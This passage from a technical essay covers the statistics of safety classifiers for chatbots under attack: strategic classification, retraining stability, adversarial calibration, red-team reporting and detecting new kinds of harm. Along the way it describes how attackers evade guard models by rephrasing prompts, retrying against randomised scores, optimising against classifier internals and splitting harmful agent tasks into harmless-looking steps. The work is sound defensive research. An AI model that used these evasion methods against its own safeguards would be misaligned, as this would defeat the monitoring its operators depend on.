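An operator could instead choose a classifier with the attacker's response in mind. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a two-move game. The operator publishes a classifier, and each person may then change their input before the classifier scores it. A person receives 1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection, minus a penalty for any change they made. They therefore change a rejected input whenever the penalty for an acceptable version is less than 2.

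Suppose prompts are harmful exactly when their original score is 0.8 or more, lowering a score by 0.1 takes 1 unit of effort, and getting past the classifier is worth 2 units. If the classifier flags scores of 0.8 and above, attackers gain by rephrasing any harmful prompt that starts below 1. If it flags scores of 0.6 and above, they have to lower a harmful prompt's score by more than 0.2, which takes more effort than it is worth. Honest users whose prompts start between 0.6 and 0.8 can still get through, so the classifier makes no mistakes, but those users have to spend effort rephrasing.

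Hardt and colleagues gave efficient algorithms for cost functions with a simple structure and proved that, for general cost functions, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard. They tested their method on 7,076 posts from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer can easily change the length of a post but loses money by removing its link. When they simulated gaming, their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

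Chatbot prompts are much harder because rewording takes almost no effort and nobody knows how much an attacker gains. If lowering a score by 0.1 cost 0.05 instead of 1, an attacker would still gain by moving a prompt from the top of the scale to the bottom, and no threshold would work. The spam example suggests scoring something the attacker can't give up. For a chatbot, this is often the harmful answer rather than the wording of the request. Liu and colleagues' results fit this idea, since the guards they tested were better calibrated on responses to jailbreaks than on the jailbreaks themselves.

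Keeping the classifier secret makes attacks harder, but Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust solution, because details leak and outsiders can learn from the classifier's decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies the case where people have to estimate an unpublished classifier from examples.

### Whether retraining settles down

Most operators respond to new attacks by retraining. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study when this process ends. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the traffic that its own deployment produces, so that retraining returns the same model. They prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

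ε × β / γ < 1

Here ε is how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit, β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes, and γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Each round of retraining changes the model by at most εβ/γ times as much as the round before. If this ratio is 0.5 and the first update moves a parameter by 0.1, the next updates move it by at most 0.05, 0.025 and so on, so the total change, including the first update, is at most 0.2. If the ratio is 1 or more, the updates may never shrink.

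A harm classifier under attack probably violates the condition. The theorem requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere, and a deep network's loss does not. Attackers also react abruptly, because a small change in the model can push a whole style of prompt over the threshold. An example from Perdomo and colleagues applies to a phrase that attackers can adopt or drop. If the classifier scores the phrase at 0.5 or more, attackers drop it, and every remaining prompt that contains it is benign. If the score is below 0.5, attackers adopt it, and every prompt that contains it is harmful. No score is stable, and an operator who keeps retraining on the latest data will switch between scores of 0 and 1 forever.

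*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difficulty extends beyond retraining. When the ratio is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a problem that probably has no efficient algorithm.

Randomisation avoids this obstacle. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) consider an operator who keeps a series of models and picks one at random for each prediction. If the models come from a no-regret method, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, the mixture is approximately stable however people respond. In the phrase example, an operator could retrain on all past data instead of only the latest. The score would settle around 0.5, sometimes just above and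 sometimes just below, and no fixed score would have done better on the same data.

That result is stable but useless for deciding whether to block the phrase. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a worse example, in which methods for finding a stable model converge to the model with the highest loss on the traffic it produces. A stable classifier gives the operator no reason to retrain, but it can still miss attacks.

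### Calibration against any adversary

One result seems to contradict much of this. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved without any assumption about shift that a forecaster who can randomise can stay calibrated on any sequence of events, even one an opponent chooses.

The forecaster and the adversary play a repeated game. In each round, the forecaster announces a probability while the adversary chooses the outcome, harmful or benign. The adversary knows the forecaster's method and all past rounds, but not the current forecast. Both choices then become public. For each forecast *p*, let *n*(*p*) be the number of times the forecaster used it and *m*(*p*) the number of those times the outcome was harmful. The total calibration error is

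Σ |*m*(*p*) − *p* × *n*(*p*)|

An adversary can defeat any forecaster that doesn't randomise. *U-Calibration* (2023) notes that the adversary can choose "benign" whenever the forecast will be at least 0.5 and "harmful" otherwise, which makes every forecast wrong by at least 0.5. The attackers in the phrase example responded this way. A forecaster that picks 0.49 or 0.51 at random prevents this, because the adversary can't make the outcome depend on which one comes up. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, note that randomising doesn't help if the adversary can see the random choice.

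Foster and Vohra's result shows that calibration is possible under attack, but its requirements are very demanding for a harm classifier, starting with the labels. The forecaster has to learn the outcome of every round, including the prompts nobody flagged. Foster and Vohra's bound on the total error after *T* rounds grows in proportion to *T*^(2/3), so the bound on the average error shrinks in proportion to *T*^(−1/3). Ignoring constant factors, it takes a million labels to guarantee an average error of 1%. If 1% of prompts are harmful, a classifier that scores every prompt zero already has an average error that low. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) lowered the exponent from 0.667 to 0.663, which would reduce the number of labels to about 860,000.

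Randomised scores also give attackers a reason to retry. If a harmful prompt's score falls below the threshold 20% of the time, an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of getting it through at least once.

The other problem is that calibrated scores can be uninformative. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give the example of a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first is useful. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, separates them:

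Brier score = calibration error + refinement error

In this formula, calibration error is the average squared gap between each forecast and the observed frequency, and refinement error is how much outcomes vary among items with the same forecast. The first forecaster has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25, all of which is refinement error.

Foster and Hart also show how to remove calibration error without losing the information in the original scores. The operator takes the earlier items that received the same score and replaces the score with the fraction of them that turned out to be harmful. This works against any adversary and needs no randomisation, but it still needs the labels.

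In the running example, suppose the classifier gives one score to flagged prompts and another to the rest. After the attack, their corrected scores would be 29% and 1.6%. Both are accurate, but the classifier still catches only 20% of harmful prompts, because the other 1,600 share a score with 97,020 benign ones. If a miss is more than about 61 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should now flag every prompt under the cost rule from the previous section. With calibrated scores, the operator can measure the problem accurately, but improving detection requires a classifier that can tell the evading prompts from benign ones.

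### What an operator can still do

Operators can plan for a limited range of attacks without predicting which will occur. Worst-case reweighting uses the detection rate for each attack family to calculate how low the overall rate could fall if the mix of attacks changed within stated limits. In this invented example, the limits let each family's share double or quadruple.

| Attack family | Current share | Detection rate | Worst mix, shares at most double | Worst mix, shares at most quadruple |
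|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 85% | 60% | 20% |
| C | 15% | 46% | 30% | 60% |
| D | 5% | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Overall detection | | 80% | 65% | 45% |

In the worst mix, the family with the lowest detection rate has as large a share as the limits allow, then the family with the next lowest rate, and so on. The operator can choose the threshold using the worst-case detection rate instead of the current one and count the extra false positives that result.

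The result depends heavily on the limits. If they apply to individual prompts instead of families, attackers can reduce detection to 20% without inventing anything, by making the 20% of harmful prompts that already get through four times as common, as in the example at the start of this section. The calculation also gives no weight to families missing from the data, so an operator should publish the list of families and the limits along with the result.

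A second classifier is a useful check if attackers have targeted only the first. Leong took 49 attacks that DeBERTa had scored as safe and ran them through other models. Llama Guard flagged 37 of them (75.5%) and Text-Moderation flagged 46 (93.9%). GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, flagged 41 and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 1,000 benign prompts. If its rates carried over to the running example, it would catch about 1,340 of the 1,600 missed prompts but also raise roughly 680 more false alarms.

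Those rates would probably fall once attackers knew about the check. In a smaller test, Leong gave the attacker access to the internals of both classifiers and let it optimise against them together, and both scores ended below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts. Two classifiers can also share a weakness that no attacker has targeted. Each of the three detectors in Biswas's study, which came from two vendors, missed at least 69% of the task-changing instructions, as did the language model Biswas used as a judge. An operator should therefore choose the second classifier by how many of the first one's misses it catches, and avoid revealing which classifier blocked a prompt.

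Red-team tests, in which people attack the system on purpose, can find weaknesses that ordinary traffic doesn't yet show. Their results should be reported separately for each attack family. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 4 of 396 jailbreak prompts and 104 of 150 task-changing instructions. Pooling these gives a miss rate of 20%, but equal numbers from each family would have given 35%. Neither figure is the probability that the next attack gets through, because the attacks weren't a random sample of future traffic and a real attacker would choose the family that the classifier misses more often. Stating how much time and access the testers had makes the counts more informative, since it gives some idea of how much effort an attack takes.

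Finally, the operator can detect attacks sooner. If the running example's service receives 100,000 prompts a day, the attack adds 1,400 misses a day, or 9,800 in a week. Labelling 500 randomly chosen unflagged prompts each day would normally turn up about one harmful prompt, and about eight during the attack. An alarm set to go off when the day's sample contains five or more harmful prompts would go off on about nine in ten days of the attack and about one ordinary day in 250.

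These prompts have to come from all of the unflagged traffic, because successful attacks may score close to zero. Once reviewers have labelled enough of the new attacks, the operator can retrain the classifier and measure every attack family again. The daily sample should continue after the update, because attackers will start looking for whatever the new version misses.

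## When a new kind of harm appears

Attackers mostly disguise harms that a policy already names. But people also find uses for a chatbot that nobody thought to forbid, so neither the labels nor the policy covers them. Suppose an operator's policy has no rule about medical devices, and users begin asking how to override the dose limits on a new insulin pump. Some want to tamper with another person's pump, while others are technicians who service pumps or patients who want more control over their own treatment.

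### Why there is nothing to calibrate against

A classifier can sometimes recognise a harm that its training data left out. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tests this by removing four topics from a small guard's training data. The guard's F1 score changed by at most 1.3 points on fraud, disinformation and violence, but fell from 87.3% to 62.2% on copyright violations. If every copyright prompt in the test was harmful, those scores imply that the detection rate fell from about 77% to 45%. A guard that wasn't trained on copyright violations probably misses requests to copy protected text because they resemble harmless requests.

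In that experiment, people had already decided that copyright violations were harmful. Nobody has decided which pump prompts are harmful, so calibration on them is undefined. Suppose 1,000 pump prompts all score 0.1. If the operator forbids only help with another person's pump, perhaps 100 of the prompts are harmful and the score is right. If the operator forbids every override, perhaps 600 are harmful and the score is far too low.

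Methods that reuse old labels also fail when the old data has no examples of the new harm. Importance weights are undefined for prompts that the old data never contained, and a class-conditional conformal threshold calibrated without harmful examples cannot guarantee a miss rate below 100%.

The confusion matrix has no entry for the new class, but the harm-rate formula still returns a plausible number. Suppose the new harm makes up 0.5% of traffic on top of the usual 1%, and the classifier in the running example flags a tenth of it. The flagged share rises only from 1.79% to 1.84%, so the formula gives a harm rate of 1.06% when the true rate is 1.5%, missing nearly all of the new harm.

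### Estimating the size of a new class

Unlabelled traffic can sometimes show how common a new class is. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, study the case where the known classes may become more or less common but otherwise look the same, and one new class may appear.

*Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a short argument to show that the new class's share of traffic can't be determined without further assumptions. Suppose 99% of live prompts come from known classes and 1% from a new one. Pick half of the known prompts at random and call them part of the new class. The new class then makes up 50.5% of traffic, but the traffic itself hasn't changed, so we can't tell which description is right however much of it we collect.

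Garg and colleagues get around this by looking for inputs that the new class never produces. Their method, PULSE, has three steps:

1. Estimate how common the known classes are relative to each other in live traffic, and resample the old data to match.
2. Train a second classifier to tell the resampled old data from the new class in live traffic.
3. Find a range of its scores that contains almost no new-class items, and compare the shares of old and live data that fall in it.

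If the range contains 20% of old prompts and 19.8% of live ones, the known classes make up 19.8/20 = 99% of live traffic and the new class makes up 1%. The last two steps are a case of learning from positive and unlabelled data, which uses examples of one class (here, the old data) and an unlabelled mixture of that class with something else.

An alternative is to solve a separate problem of this kind for each known class and subtract the estimated shares from 100%, but the errors add up. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, this method's estimate of the new class's share was off by 29.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for PULSE.

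Garg and colleagues prove that the shares are identifiable under either of two conditions. The first, separability, holds when the new class has no inputs in common with the known classes and the known classes have distinct distributions. The second, strong positivity, allows some overlap, but each known class must have some inputs that no other class has, known or new.

Separability fails for the insulin pump because a technician and someone tampering with the pump can type the same words. Strong positivity may still hold, because some harmless prompts, such as requests for soup recipes, never belong to the new class. If the known harms also have prompts unique to them, the operator could in principle infer the new class's share from a fall in the share of recipe requests.

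That inference depends on the rest of the benign traffic staying the same. If people cook less in summer and recipes fall from 20% of prompts to 19%, the method would report a new class making up 5% of traffic. Technicians' questions about a newly released pump are also new, so the estimated class would include them along with the questions about tampering. Even if the estimated share were correct, it would not show which of two identical questions came from the tamperer.

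The new class in the experiments was also much larger than a new harm is likely to be, making up between 22% and 64% of the data. PULSE's average error ranged from 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. On newsgroup posts it was 6.1 points, six times the total harm rate in the running example.

Liu and colleagues offer a model that allows new and known classes to overlap. It assumes that the density of every class *k* has the form

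f_k(*x*) = f_0(*x*) × exp(α_k + β_k · φ(*x*))

where f_0 is the density of one known class, φ(*x*) is a list of chosen features, such as an embedding, and α_k and β_k are parameters to estimate. Under mild conditions this identifies every share and gives confidence intervals. But the new harm has to follow the formula too, and the operator can't check that without examples of it.

### When unfamiliar inputs are detectable

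Out-of-distribution detection is harder still, because the algorithm learns only from old data and then has to recognise whatever comes from elsewhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, studies when this is learnable. Learnable here means that, with enough old data, one algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error for every combination of old and new distributions under consideration.

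Detection is provably not learnable when every combination is possible, mainly because of overlap. If technicians and tamperers send the same question, whether to reject it depends on what share of the senders are tamperers. Collecting more of the old data doesn't help, because it contains no information about that share.

Detection can also fail when the old and new distributions don't overlap, because an unfamiliar prompt might belong to a rare part of the old distribution or to a new one. Fang and colleagues show that, for fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Prompts of limited length meet this condition, but there are too many for any dataset to cover.

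Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They confirm that a lack of overlap between the old and new distributions is not enough to make detection learnable, even with no restriction on the model, but prove that a known minimum distance between old and new inputs is enough. The algorithm can then accept only inputs within that distance of one it has already seen. The amount of data it needs may depend on the old distribution, unless that distribution lies within a region of known size. Without a minimum distance, detection is still learnable if the distributions don't overlap and either the old or the new ones have smooth enough densities.

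This may be why detectors do well on benchmarks whose new classes look nothing like the old ones. It helps little with the pump, where a harmful question may be identical to an ordinary one.

### What an outlier test finds

An operator can still search for unusual prompts and control how many ordinary ones the search flags. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare each new prompt with *n* reference prompts that were not used to train the outlier score:

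p = (1 + number of reference prompts at least as unusual) / (*n* + 1)

If the new prompt comes from the same distribution as the reference prompts, p is 0.1% or lower at most 0.1% of the time. The smallest possible p is 1/(*n* + 1), so a test at the 0.1% level needs at least 999 reference prompts.

Suppose traffic contains a million benign prompts and 100 that involve tampering. If the test flags 1,000 of the benign prompts and 50 of the tampering prompts, reviewers have to read 21 flagged prompts for each harmful one they find.

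As with other conformal thresholds, the 1,000 is an average. With any one sample of 999 reference prompts, the number of false alarms would usually be between about 25 and 3,700. With 99,999 reference prompts, the range narrows to about 800 to 1,200.

Operators can also limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged prompts that are benign, to a chosen level α. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of *m* prompts, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest is at most *k*α/*m*, and flags the *k* prompts with the smallest p-values. Flagging 50 prompts out of a million with α at 10% requires p-values of about 0.000005 or lower, which takes at least 200,000 reference prompts. With that minimum, each flagged prompt would have to look more unusual than all 200,000, so the procedure would miss a tamperer's question that resembles a technician's.

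Combining weak evidence from many prompts is risky because their p-values depend on the same reference sample, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) illustrates. An unlucky sample shifts all the p-values together. Bates and colleagues show that with large samples and three times as many new prompts as reference prompts, Fisher's test, a standard way of combining p-values, raises false alarms 20.5% of the time when it is meant to raise them 5% of the time.

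A larger problem is that the test detects unfamiliar prompts, and in a specialised domain most of these are legitimate. Suppose 2% of the million benign prompts come from a new group of engineers whose questions are unlike anything in the reference sample, and the test flags 30% of these prompts. That adds 6,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of all flagged prompts are then harmful. These false alarms don't violate the test's statistical guarantee, which covers only prompts drawn from the reference distribution.

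Random auditing can find a harm whether or not it looks unusual, but it takes far more labels. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 prompts, the rule of three implies that an operator has to label about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one example. At 500 labels a day, that takes 600 days.

The tampering in the example is ten times as common as that, but 1,050 random prompts would still have only about a 10% chance of including a case. The 1,050 prompts flagged by the outlier test include 50 cases. Outlier tests are therefore the more efficient way to find a first example, and random audits are a slow way to check for harms that those tests miss. Reviewers of either sample need a label for "harmful but not covered by the policy", or they may correctly mark the first example as permitted under the policy and move on.

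### Familiar harm in unfamiliar formats

Some harms are new to a classifier only because of their format. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 harmful tasks for computer-use agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and use other tools. The harms were familiar, such as stealing data and deleting files, but each task consisted of steps that looked legitimate on their own. The table shows the share of tasks that each of four guards flagged as it was given more of the steps.

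| Guard | First step | First two steps | First three steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.1% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 2.3% | 5.3% | 11.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1.4% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.9% | 3.5% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

Even when shown every step, the best guard missed nearly three quarters of the tasks. The largest Qwen3Guard did no better than the smallest, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that training data matter more here than model size. The guards read only the instructions, not the agents' actions. The benchmark also has no harmless tasks, so it cannot be used to measure how many false alarms a lower threshold would cause.

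Training on several formats helps only partly. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 1,000 safety cases as a conversation, an agent's log and a log of several agents working together. They then trained the smallest Qwen3Guard model to give different versions of the same case similar internal representations. They also penalised it for being more confident about one version than its performance on the others justified. The table shows the model's results on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, before and after this training.

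| Benchmark | F1 before | F1 after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agent logs) | 9.8% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 7.9% |
| PolicyGuardBench (stated policies) | 4.3% | 64.8% | 41.4% | 10.0% |
| DynaBench (stated policies) | 56.7% | 74.9% | 39.5% | 5.9% |

These are large gains for such a small model, but with F1 scores of 65% to 75%, it still makes many errors. The guard's training data included agent logs, so ATBench tests it on a different kind of agent log, not on agents as a new domain. Pham and colleagues do not claim that the guard is robust to entirely new areas of harm.

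The confidence penalty had little effect on F1 but accounted for much of the improvement in ECE. Better calibration also made it more practical to pass uncertain cases to a reviewer, because the guard handled 73% to 78% of cases itself, compared with 34% to 42% without calibration. That is still too few for a large service, since deferring even a fifth of 100,000 daily prompts would send 20,000 to reviewers.

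### From first sighting to a calibrated class

An operator who can't recognise a new harm automatically can still collect labels for it in stages, restricting more benign use at first and less later. Suppose 1,000 of the prompts in the outlier example concern the insulin pump, including all 100 that involve tampering. The figures below are per million prompts.

| Stage | What the operator does | Cost to benign users |
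|---|---|---|
| Abstain and route | Sends unusual prompts to a reviewer or a less capable model | 1,000 get a slower or weaker answer |
| Cluster and review | Groups the unusual prompts by topic and reads some from each group | Reviewers read private conversations |
| Collect examples | Asks experts and searches incident reports | No new restrictions, but possible victims remain unprotected |
| Write a rule | Decides which pump requests are harmful | Some legitimate uses may become forbidden |
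| Block broadly | Blocks the whole topic | 900 lose an answer |
| Narrow the block | Releases safe subtopics, then sets a calibrated threshold | 500 lose an answer, later 45 |

Routing suits the first stage because about 95% of the unusual prompts are benign, which makes refusing them all hard to justify. Clustering then helps reviewers find more of the harmful prompts for the same amount of reading. If 300 of the 1,050 flagged prompts concern the pump, including the 50 harmful ones, reading 30 from that group would turn up about five cases of tampering, compared with one or two from reading 30 of the whole set.

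Experts should write permitted requests as well as harmful ones. Otherwise, the classifier may learn to flag every request that mentions a related term, such as "pump". In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used written rules describing permitted and harmful content to generate training data for Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers. An early prototype, which covered several kinds of weapon, refused about 44% of traffic. A later version had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, after changes that included a much longer list of permitted content and new thresholds.

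Invented examples can train a classifier, but calibrating it requires the mix of prompts that users send. If experts write 50 harmful prompts and 50 permitted ones, the 50% harm rate reflects only how many of each they wrote.

A broad block can supply that mix. Anthropic used a similar block when it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked, and relaxed it later. Reviewers can label every pump prompt the block catches, or a random sample of them, so within the topic their labels don't depend on which prompts a harm classifier flagged. The earliest labels are the most useful, because patients soon give up and tamperers rephrase.

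Suppose 400 of the pump prompts concern batteries and error codes. If reviewers label 300 prompts of this kind and find none harmful, up to about 1% of such prompts could still be harmful. Unblocking this subtopic would restore answers to about 400 benign users per million prompts and let through at most about four harmful requests.

Labelling all 1,000 pump prompts gives the operator 100 harmful examples and 900 benign ones, enough to fit a simple calibration map for the topic. If the new threshold flags 90 of the harmful prompts and 5% of the benign ones, 45 benign users get no answer and ten harmful requests get through. The operator should also keep sampling traffic outside the topic, because the block misses tamperers who don't mention the pump.
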